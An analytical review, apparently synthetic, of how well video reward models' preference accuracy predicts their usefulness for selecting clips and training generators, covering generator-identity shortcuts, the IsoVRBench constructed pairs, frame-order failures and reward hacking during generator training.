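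The size of the differences from the human win rates is also a poor guide to accuracy. A version of VideoReward that Li and colleagues trained further on their own pairs scores Kling's video higher in 81.2% of Kling's comparisons and CogVideo's in 9.7% of CogVideo's. Its win rates are further from the human ones overall, but it agrees with the human preference on 63.5% of pairs. A better test of the familiarity claim would use the 12 generators in VideoGen-RewardBench, at least half of which are new to VideoReward.

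### Pairs that differ in one property

Taking both clips from the same generator rules out the shortcut. *IsoVRBench* does this for five of its eight types of pair. Li and colleagues start with an "anchor" clip from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 and make a second clip that is worse in a known way. They require that people notice the change, that it affect only the property being tested, and that the result still look like something a generator might produce.

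The 8,000 pairs, 1,000 of each type, come from 7,129 prompts. Model ties count as wrong in the accuracies below, and the last column is the share of checked pairs on which people preferred the anchor.

| How the worse clip is made | Property tested | VideoReward | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut the anchor into six segments and reorder them | motion | 60.8 | 60.8 (VideoReward) | 100 |
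| keep 8 to 12 frames and hold each until the next, so that the clip stutters | motion | 71.6 | 71.6 (VideoReward) | 93 |
| keep 8 or 12 frames and regenerate everything between them | motion | 84.7 | 84.7 (VideoReward) | 100 |
| change or remove one detail in the prompt, then generate again from the same noise | text alignment | 74.1 | 78.9 (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 98 |
| generate again with 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | visual quality | 78.5 | 80.5 (VideoScore v1) | 84 |
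| continue the anchor's first frame with a weaker Wan model | overall | 73.6 | 76.3 (VideoScore v1.1) | 98 |
| use the same prompt with that weaker model | overall | 77.9 | 89.6 (PickScore) | 98 |
| use the same prompt with the smallest Wan model | overall | 64.9 | 81.6 (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 100 |
| **Average** | | **73.3** | | **96.4** |

In the last three types of pair, the two clips also come from different generators. These pairs resemble those in ordinary benchmarks, and someone who knew which generator made each clip would get all of them right.

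For pairs with a changed prompt, the reward model scores both clips against the original prompt. If the original prompt asks for a red car and the edited one for a blue car, the clip of the blue car should score lower, even if the two clips look equally good.

Li and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 45 pairs of each type, mixed with eight pairs of identical clips. The raters could answer "no difference", and did so for all 64 identical pairs. On the real pairs, they agreed with the intended label in 347 of 360 cases. Seven of the 13 disagreements came from the pairs with fewer denoising steps.

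### Accuracy with and without a change of generator

VideoReward has the highest average of the nine reward models, 73.3%, because three of the eight types test motion and it leads on all three. Averaged over the other five, it would be fourth, behind the two UnifiedReward models and PickScore. The general-purpose judges GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B average 70.1% and 69.3% over all eight types.

Grouping the types by whether the generator changes tests the shortcut more directly. This comparison excludes model ties because some models tie often.

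| Model | Same generator (five types) | Weaker generator (three types) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| VisionReward | 64.9 | 82.0 |
| VideoScore v1 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 63.0 | 80.3 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 62.4 | 82.2 |
| VideoScore2 | 61.4 | 70.4 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 60.3 | 79.3 |
| LiFT | 50.8 | 50.5 |

Seven of the nine models are 9 to 20 points more accurate when the worse clip comes from a weaker generator. Recognising the generator would produce this gap, but PickScore's result suggests that the models are judging the clips themselves. PickScore was trained on choices between still images in 2023, before any of the Wan models existed, so it can't have learned whose clips people usually prefer and must be responding to something visible in the frames. A weaker generator makes a clip worse in several ways at once, which gives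 a model more differences to detect.

Li and colleagues suspect that VideoReward relies on generator identity. Yet it is the most accurate of the nine models when both clips come from the same generator, and it does no better when the generators differ, so its accuracy clearly doesn't depend entirely on recognising the generator. It may still favour particular generators it was trained on, which this test can't show because it includes none of them.

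For the other models, high accuracy on pairs from different generators poorly predicts how well they rank clips from the same generator. PickScore is right on 81% of pairs from different generators and 63% of pairs from the same one.

### Frame order

The reordered clips are the hardest type for reward models and among the easiest for people. Both clips in a pair contain the same frames, so a model that looks only at the quality of individual frames cannot tell them apart. People preferred the original in all 45 pairs they checked, while the best reward model, VideoReward, got 60.8% right.

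PickScore is a useful baseline because it scores frames one at a time and so can't respond to their order. It should therefore score 50%, but it scores 45%, which is too far off to be chance with 1,000 pairs. It takes only six frames from each clip, and reordering changes which frames it takes, which evidently gives the reordered clips a slight advantage. A score within a few points of 50%, such as UnifiedReward-2.0's 53.1% without ties or VideoScore2's 54.0%, is therefore no evidence that a model does or doesn't respond to order. VideoReward scores just far enough above 50% to count as evidence that it does.

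Sampling too few frames seems to explain only some of these errors. VideoReward takes ten frames from each clip, fewer than two per segment, and a jump between two frames half a second apart can look like fast movement. As the frame count increases, its accuracy rises from about 49% with four frames to 66.1% at best. More frames also raise the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B on the stuttering clips by up to 18.9 and 16.2 points, but lower it on the reordered clips by 6.6 and 6.1 points. VisionReward stays below chance on both types of clip at every frame count.

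A small model can learn to spot reordered segments, since one with two billion parameters reached 85% after Li and colleagues trained it on pairs of this kind.

Published benchmark results are a poor guide to this weakness. The two UnifiedReward models lead both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, but they score only 53.1% and 48.5% on the reordered clips when ties are excluded. VideoReward does best on those clips but ranks third on VideoGen-RewardBench, seventh on GenAI-Bench and last on VBench-2.0.

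Li and colleagues compared the nine models' ranking on reordered clips with their rankings on five published benchmarks, including two that test whether models understand the order of events in a video. The rank correlations range from −0.15 to +0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, and none is statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relation, and the individual cases are stronger evidence.

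GenAI-Bench ranks the nine models in exactly the same order as one of the weaker-generator types, which fits the idea that it mostly measures whether a model can tell a strong generator's clips from a weak one's. Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that existing benchmarks separate models only by generator identity and text alignment. They report a correlation of +0.73 between VideoGen-RewardBench and the stuttering clips, where both clips come from the same generator. This could be due to chance, since about two of the 40 correlations they calculated would pass the usual threshold by chance, but it doesn't support their conclusion.

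### Limits of constructed pairs

The reordering test cuts a clip into six pieces and rearranges them, which no generator does. This creates up to five sudden jumps, and people may be reacting to the jumps instead of the order of events. A model that misses the jumps could still be good at catching faults that generators do produce, such as an extra arm or a bite that leaves the food whole. None of the eight types tests those faults directly. Li and colleagues also used the 1,000 anchors with the most movement for this test, so the result doesn't describe a typical clip.

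All the clips come from the Wan family, and the better clip in each pair comes from the same model. The ranking of reward models might be different for clips from Kling or Veo. Researchers could test this by making reordered and stuttering clips from the videos in VideoGen-RewardBench, since those two types require only a finished video.

The labels are also based on the assumption that the anchor is always better, but a weaker generator will sometimes produce the better clip, and an edit to the prompt will sometimes make no visible difference. When people agree with all 45 labels they check, up to about 7% of the 1,000 labels could still be wrong. That is too few to explain an accuracy of 60.8%, but enough to matter for a model that scores above 90%.

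Accuracies were lower with 16 denoising steps than with 8, so the 73.3% average also depends on how much worse the researchers made each clip.

Finally, these pairs contain almost no trade-offs, because one clip is worse in some respect and is meant to be no better in any other. Real choices are often between a sharp clip that ignores part of the prompt and a blurry one that follows it. A model can do well on every type of constructed pair without weighing sharpness against prompt-following as people do.

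### Unaltered pairs from one generator

Researchers can avoid both the shortcut and the artificial changes by running one generator twice on the same prompt and asking people which clip they prefer. Tests of text reward models already work similarly. *RM-Bench* (2024) takes the good and the bad answer from the same language model, because a reward model might otherwise just reward the style of powerful models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) takes 32 answers to each question from one language model and checks them automatically, for example by running code.

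In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected human choices on 9,146 pairs of video clips with sound, where the same generator made both clips from different starting noise. They also made 4,390 easier pairs with clips from different generators, and warn that a model trained only on easy pairs may learn "superficial model-specific cues". In pilot studies of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of the easy pairs but only 60% of the same-generator pairs. Clips from the same generator differ less, which makes them harder for any judge to compare, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini relied on recognising the generators.

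Some evidence from text suggests that taking all the answers from one model makes little difference to reward models' scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared two ways of building a test of factual accuracy: taking all four answers to a question from the same language model, or drawing them from a mixed pool. Neither version was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. The result may not carry over to video preferences, because the generators' names alone predict three quarters of those labels, whereas a wrong answer in a factual test counts as wrong even when a strong language model wrote it.

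## Whether higher accuracy makes a better training signal

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on existing clips, but a generator trained with that model produces new ones. Training leads the generator to make more clips that score high, whether or not people like them. Its clips become less like those in the test, so training itself causes a generator shift. When scores rise while quality falls, researchers call it reward hacking.

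*CoRe* (2026) tracks this drift by training a reward model on preference pairs, freezing it, and training a video generator to raise its score. The score rose rapidly, but the clips began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. In another run, ordinary training alongside the reward slowed the damage, but over 1,000 steps the score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. At step 500, the reward model scored generated clips above real ones (0.753 vs. 0.554).

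Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the reward and a separate check, PickScore, rose together early in training, but PickScore later stalled or fell. The generator sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt, and it drifted towards an anime style, because the reward model gave higher scores to both. An accuracy test can easily miss such a bias, since two images made from the same prompt will often both contain people or both lack them.

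### Equal accuracy, different training

Accuracy depends only on which clip scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Group relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the generator towards or away from a clip. The three invented reward models below rank four clips in the same, correct order, so each is 100% accurate.

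| | Worst clip | Third | Second | Best clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model A, advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Model B, scores | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Model B, advantages | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.50 | +1.73 |
| Model C, scores | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Model C, advantages | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

Model B pushes the generator away from the second-best clip and strongly towards a single winner. If that clip scored highest because of a quirk, the generator learns the quirk. Model C barely distinguishes the clips, yet it trains the generator exactly as Model A does. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to small score gaps that get inflated in this way. With the image reward model HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the pictures became badly oversaturated and started to collapse at around step 160.

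A reward model's scores can also saturate at the top of the scale. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a vision-language model that gave a perfect score of 1.0 to a visibly glitchy clip of a maze being solved. When every clip in a group gets the top score, their advantages are all zero, so the generator learns nothing from that group.

### IsoVRM and VideoReward

Li and colleagues trained the same generator with three reward models and asked people to compare the results. IsoVRM-Q2, mentioned earlier, learned from 160,000 constructed pairs instead of human labels. IsoVRM-VR is VideoReward with further training on the same pairs. The accuracies below exclude ties.

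| | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, VideoGen-RewardBench | 71.5 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy, GenAI-Bench | 67.9 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Accuracy, MJ-Bench-Video | 61.2 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| Accuracy, VBench-2.0 labels | 60.1 | 63.5 | 56.3 |
| Human comparisons won by the trained generator | 55.4% | 51.2% | 43.3% |

The VBench-2.0 accuracies are for all its decided pairs, not the four-dimension subset on which VideoReward scored 50.6%.

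GenAI-Bench ranks the three reward models in exactly the reverse order of people's preferences for their generators, with VideoReward first although people liked its generator least. VideoGen-RewardBench ranks IsoVRM-Q2 last, although people liked its generator most. The VBench-2.0 labels correctly rank VideoReward last but swap the other two. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a match or a reversal could easily be due to chance.

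The human result is also less certain than the percentages suggest. After 300 training steps, each generator made one clip for each of the same 80 new prompts, and people judged every pairing in three rounds. IsoVRM-Q2's generator beat VideoReward's in 56.2% of 240 decisions, and IsoVRM-VR's did so in 57.1%. Because the three rounds repeat the same 80 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 or 8 percentage points, so neither result alone rules out an even split. Together, the two generators won 272 of 480 decisions, which is close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

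Agreement between the rounds was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The raters don't seem to have been careless. Within a round, the three choices for a prompt formed a circle (A beating B, B beating C and C beating A) in only 5 of 240 cases, whereas random choices would do that a quarter of the time. The rounds may have disagreed because the clips were close and people's tastes differed.

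Li and colleagues also scored the generators automatically with VBench-2.0. Both IsoVRM models have higher averages, but their lead comes from one or two of the 18 dimensions.

| Dimensions counted | Original generator | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 18 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| without multi-view consistency | 48.3 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| without multi-view consistency and diversity | 48.3 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |

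On multi-view consistency, the two IsoVRM generators score about 70 and VideoReward's scores 33.4. Without that dimension, IsoVRM-Q2's generator falls behind VideoReward's. Without diversity as well, IsoVRM-VR's does too, and IsoVRM-Q2's drops below the generator it started from. (The paper states that removing multi-view consistency alone can also reverse IsoVRM-VR's lead, but its own figures show otherwise.)

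Even if the IsoVRM models are better training signals, their human-free labels may have little to do with it. The generator in this experiment was Wan's five-billion-parameter model, which also made the worse clip in 40,000 of the IsoVRM training pairs. The IsoVRM models had therefore already learned how its clips differ from those of a stronger Wan model, while VideoReward was not trained on any Wan clips. Li and colleagues also trained a version of IsoVRM-Q2 without any pairs from weaker generators, and it lost only 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench. Training a generator with that version would show how much training on the generator's own clips mattered.

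IsoVRM-Q2 also shows that a model can be very accurate on data resembling its training set and much less accurate on human preferences. It averages about 96% on IsoVRBench, which has new prompts but degrades clips in the same eight ways as the training set, and 60% to 72% on the four sets of human labels.

### One reward model, two outcomes

Liu and colleagues got very different generators from the same reward model. They used pairs labelled by VideoReward in two versions of direct preference optimisation, both of which use a coefficient β to limit how far the generator can move from its starting point. One version keeps β constant, while the other multiplies it by (1 − t)², where t is the noise level, so the limit is a quarter as strong at t = 0.5 and a hundredth as strong at t = 0.9.

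The version with the weakening limit, described earlier, won 88% of comparisons on visual quality and 28% on text alignment by VideoReward's own scores. The version with a constant limit won 91% and 68% on the same prompts. VideoReward's accuracy was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference.

VideoReward's text alignment score reflected the loss, so the 28% by itself isn't a case of the generator exploiting an error in the reward model. The generator traded a lower text alignment score for higher scores on the other dimensions. When Liu and colleagues steered a generator with no weight on text alignment, its win rate on that dimension was almost the same, at 27%.

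Better evidence of reward hacking comes from VBench's prompts, where a separate automatic score is available.

| | Original | Weakening limit | Constant limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality wins, by VideoReward | 50% | 87.8% | 93.4% |
| Text alignment wins, by VideoReward | 50% | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| VBench quality score | 84.37 | 81.52 | 84.19 |
| VBench semantic score | 78.46 | 78.42 | 80.26 |

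With the weakening limit, VideoReward rated the new clips higher on visual quality for 88% of prompts, while VBench's quality score fell by almost 3 points. Even with the constant limit, which had a 93% win rate, VBench's quality score did not rise. The two measures can differ because VBench's score also covers motion and consistency, but a win rate from the reward model used in training is clearly poor evidence of improvement. Liu and colleagues report, however, that human raters favoured the constant version.

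"Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback" acknowledges that VideoReward may keep giving high scores to clips that people find much worse. It attributes this to the reward being differentiable, which lets a generator be trained on the reward's gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because preference training uses only the order of the two scores. Too much preference training also seriously damaged the generator, though training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network limited the damage.

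### SoliReward's claim about new generators

Lian and colleagues argue that accuracy on clips from unfamiliar generators predicts a reward model's usefulness better than in-domain accuracy does. This is plausible because any generator becomes unfamiliar to the reward model as training changes it. They cite *RewardDance* (2025), which enlarged a reward model from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and found that larger versions consistently produced better generators. This finding fits SoliReward's own results, where size helped mainly on new generators, but it is indirect evidence for the claim.

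Their own experiments don't settle the question. They report both kinds of accuracy and a training result for three reward models: VideoReward's motion score, SoliReward, and apparently a version of SoliReward that uses the probability of the word "yes" as its score. Both accuracies rank the three models in the same order as the generators trained with them, so neither predicts the training result better here. The generator they trained was Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Several of the researchers work at Tencent Hunyuan, so their in-house training clips may resemble HunyuanVideo's output more than the "unfamiliar" test clips do.

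The experiments show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to different results. Each row below is a SoliReward model trained in a different way. Human fidelity is VBench-2.0's automatic score for bodies, clothes and identity. It was 0.8426 before training.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy | Human fidelity of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| good–bad pairs | 77.63 | 0.8693 |
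| the same, plus good–good and bad–bad ties | 77.78 | 0.8700 |
| good–bad pairs and good–good ties | 78.27 | 0.8999 |
| the same, plus a penalty for misjudging pass or fail | 78.32 | 0.8826 |

The accuracies differ by at most 0.7 points, while the largest gain in human fidelity is more than twice the smallest. Another table lists the third model's accuracy as 78.48% with the same training result, so the order of the accuracies is uncertain. The training results are uncertain too, because each appears to come from a single run and none from human judgments.

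Lian and colleagues attribute the results to the gaps between scores. The good–good ties prevent extreme scores like Model B's. The pass-or-fail penalty shrinks the average gap between good and bad clips from 3.72 to 2.97, which they say hides fine differences. But a smaller average gap can't do harm by itself, because dividing by the group's standard deviation restores it. The penalty must have changed the relative sizes of the gaps or the order of some clips.

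Their text alignment results are a reason not to rely on accuracy alone. VideoReward's text alignment score was at chance on both of their test sets, yet training HunyuanVideo with it raised VBench's semantic score from 0.7334 to 0.7421. Training with SoliReward raised it to 0.7544. VideoReward's gain is small and may be noise. But group relative training compares only clips for the same prompt. If the test pairs, like SoliReward's training pairs, could combine clips from different prompts, the tests measured an ability that training doesn't need.

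### RewardVerse as a training reward

Tang and colleagues report another case where the less accurate model did better, with RewardVerse beating VideoReward. They used each to train Wan2.2's 14-billion-parameter model for visual quality, with otherwise identical settings. RewardVerse is almost 10 points less accurate than VideoReward on the visual quality labels of VideoGen-RewardBench.

| VBench score | Original | VideoReward | RewardVerse |
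|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Average of six quality dimensions | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Average of three text dimensions | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Human action | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.950 |

They conclude that RewardVerse is less prone to reward hacking, but its advantage in imaging quality is only 0.005, and its larger advantage on text may come from very few clips. Human action appears to be one of the three text dimensions, and changes in its scores account for nearly all of the changes in the text average. Those scores are all multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with 20 clips. If there were 20, VideoReward's drop amounts to two clips and RewardVerse's gain to one.

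The test clips had 17 frames, or about one second at Wan's usual frame rate. If the training clips were as short, VideoReward, which samples two frames per second, scored each one from only about two frames. People didn't compare the results, so the experiment mainly shows that a large lead in accuracy doesn't guarantee a better generator.

### Picking the best of eight

Accuracy should be a better guide when the reward model only selects clips than when it trains the generator, because selection doesn't change the generator. Picking the best of eight clips can make a given clip at most eight times as likely to appear, while training has no such limit.

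A simple model relates accuracy to the quality of the chosen clip. Suppose that quality and scores for one prompt both follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Pairwise accuracy is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the chosen clip is on average 1.42ρ standard deviations better than a random one.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the best of eight, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 1.42 |

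Raising a reward model's accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain from training. This holds only if accuracy is measured on pairs of videos from one generator, and most published figures aren't measured that way.

*FIRM-Video* tests selection on three generators. For each prompt, a reward model picks one of eight clips, and VBench scores the choice.

| Selected by | LaVie | CogVideoX-2B | Wan2.1-1.3B |
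|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 79.42 | 78.57 | 80.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.03 | 78.49 | 81.43 |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.45 | 78.35 | 81.70 |
| VideoScore2 | 79.95 | 78.67 | 81.64 |
| FIRM-Video-8B | 80.72 | 79.68 | 82.36 |

FIRM-Video-8B comes first each time, by 0.27 to 1.01 points. Its lead on LaVie is smaller than the noise. The number of clips can't affect a random choice, yet random selection scored about 79.9 in a separate test with 16 clips, half a point more than in the table.

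Preference accuracy doesn't predict these clip-selection results well. FIRM-Video-8B and InternVL3-8B score almost the same on overall preference in MJ-Bench-Video (27.81 and 27.21, with that paper's unusual scoring of ties), yet FIRM-Video-8B selects better clips for all three generators. InternVL3-8B scores 6 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B but selects worse clips for CogVideoX-2B. The MJ-Bench-Video test is small, so some of this may be chance.

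The selection test also differs from ordinary use. FIRM-Video-8B gives three scores, and the researchers used whichever best matched the VBench dimension being measured, so they never had to pick the best clip overall. They evaluated the chosen clips with VBench rather than human raters, and they left training a generator with FIRM-Video-8B to future work.

### Choosing a reward model

When a reward model is used to select clips, the most useful figure is its accuracy on pairs from the same generator, labelled by people who want the same things as the generator's users. A few hundred such pairs are more informative than thousands from other generators.

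For training, accuracy is more useful for ruling out reward models than for ranking the rest. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) sorts image reward models into strong and weak by their accuracy, and hypothesises that generators exploit the weak ones more easily. The hypothesis is reasonable when the accuracy gap is large, since a reward model that can't detect better text alignment is unlikely to improve it in a generator. But the video experiments show that a lead of a few points, and perhaps even 10, can fail to produce a better generator.

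A short training run with each remaining candidate is a more direct test. Human raters should compare the resulting clips with the original generator's at several stages, because scores and quality may rise together at first but diverge later. They should also track qualities that training may reduce, such as the amount of motion. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 780 comparisons on different prompts, nearly ten times as many prompts as Li and colleagues used. Their training runs needed 128 high-end GPUs each, which is a strong reason to eliminate candidates by accuracy first.
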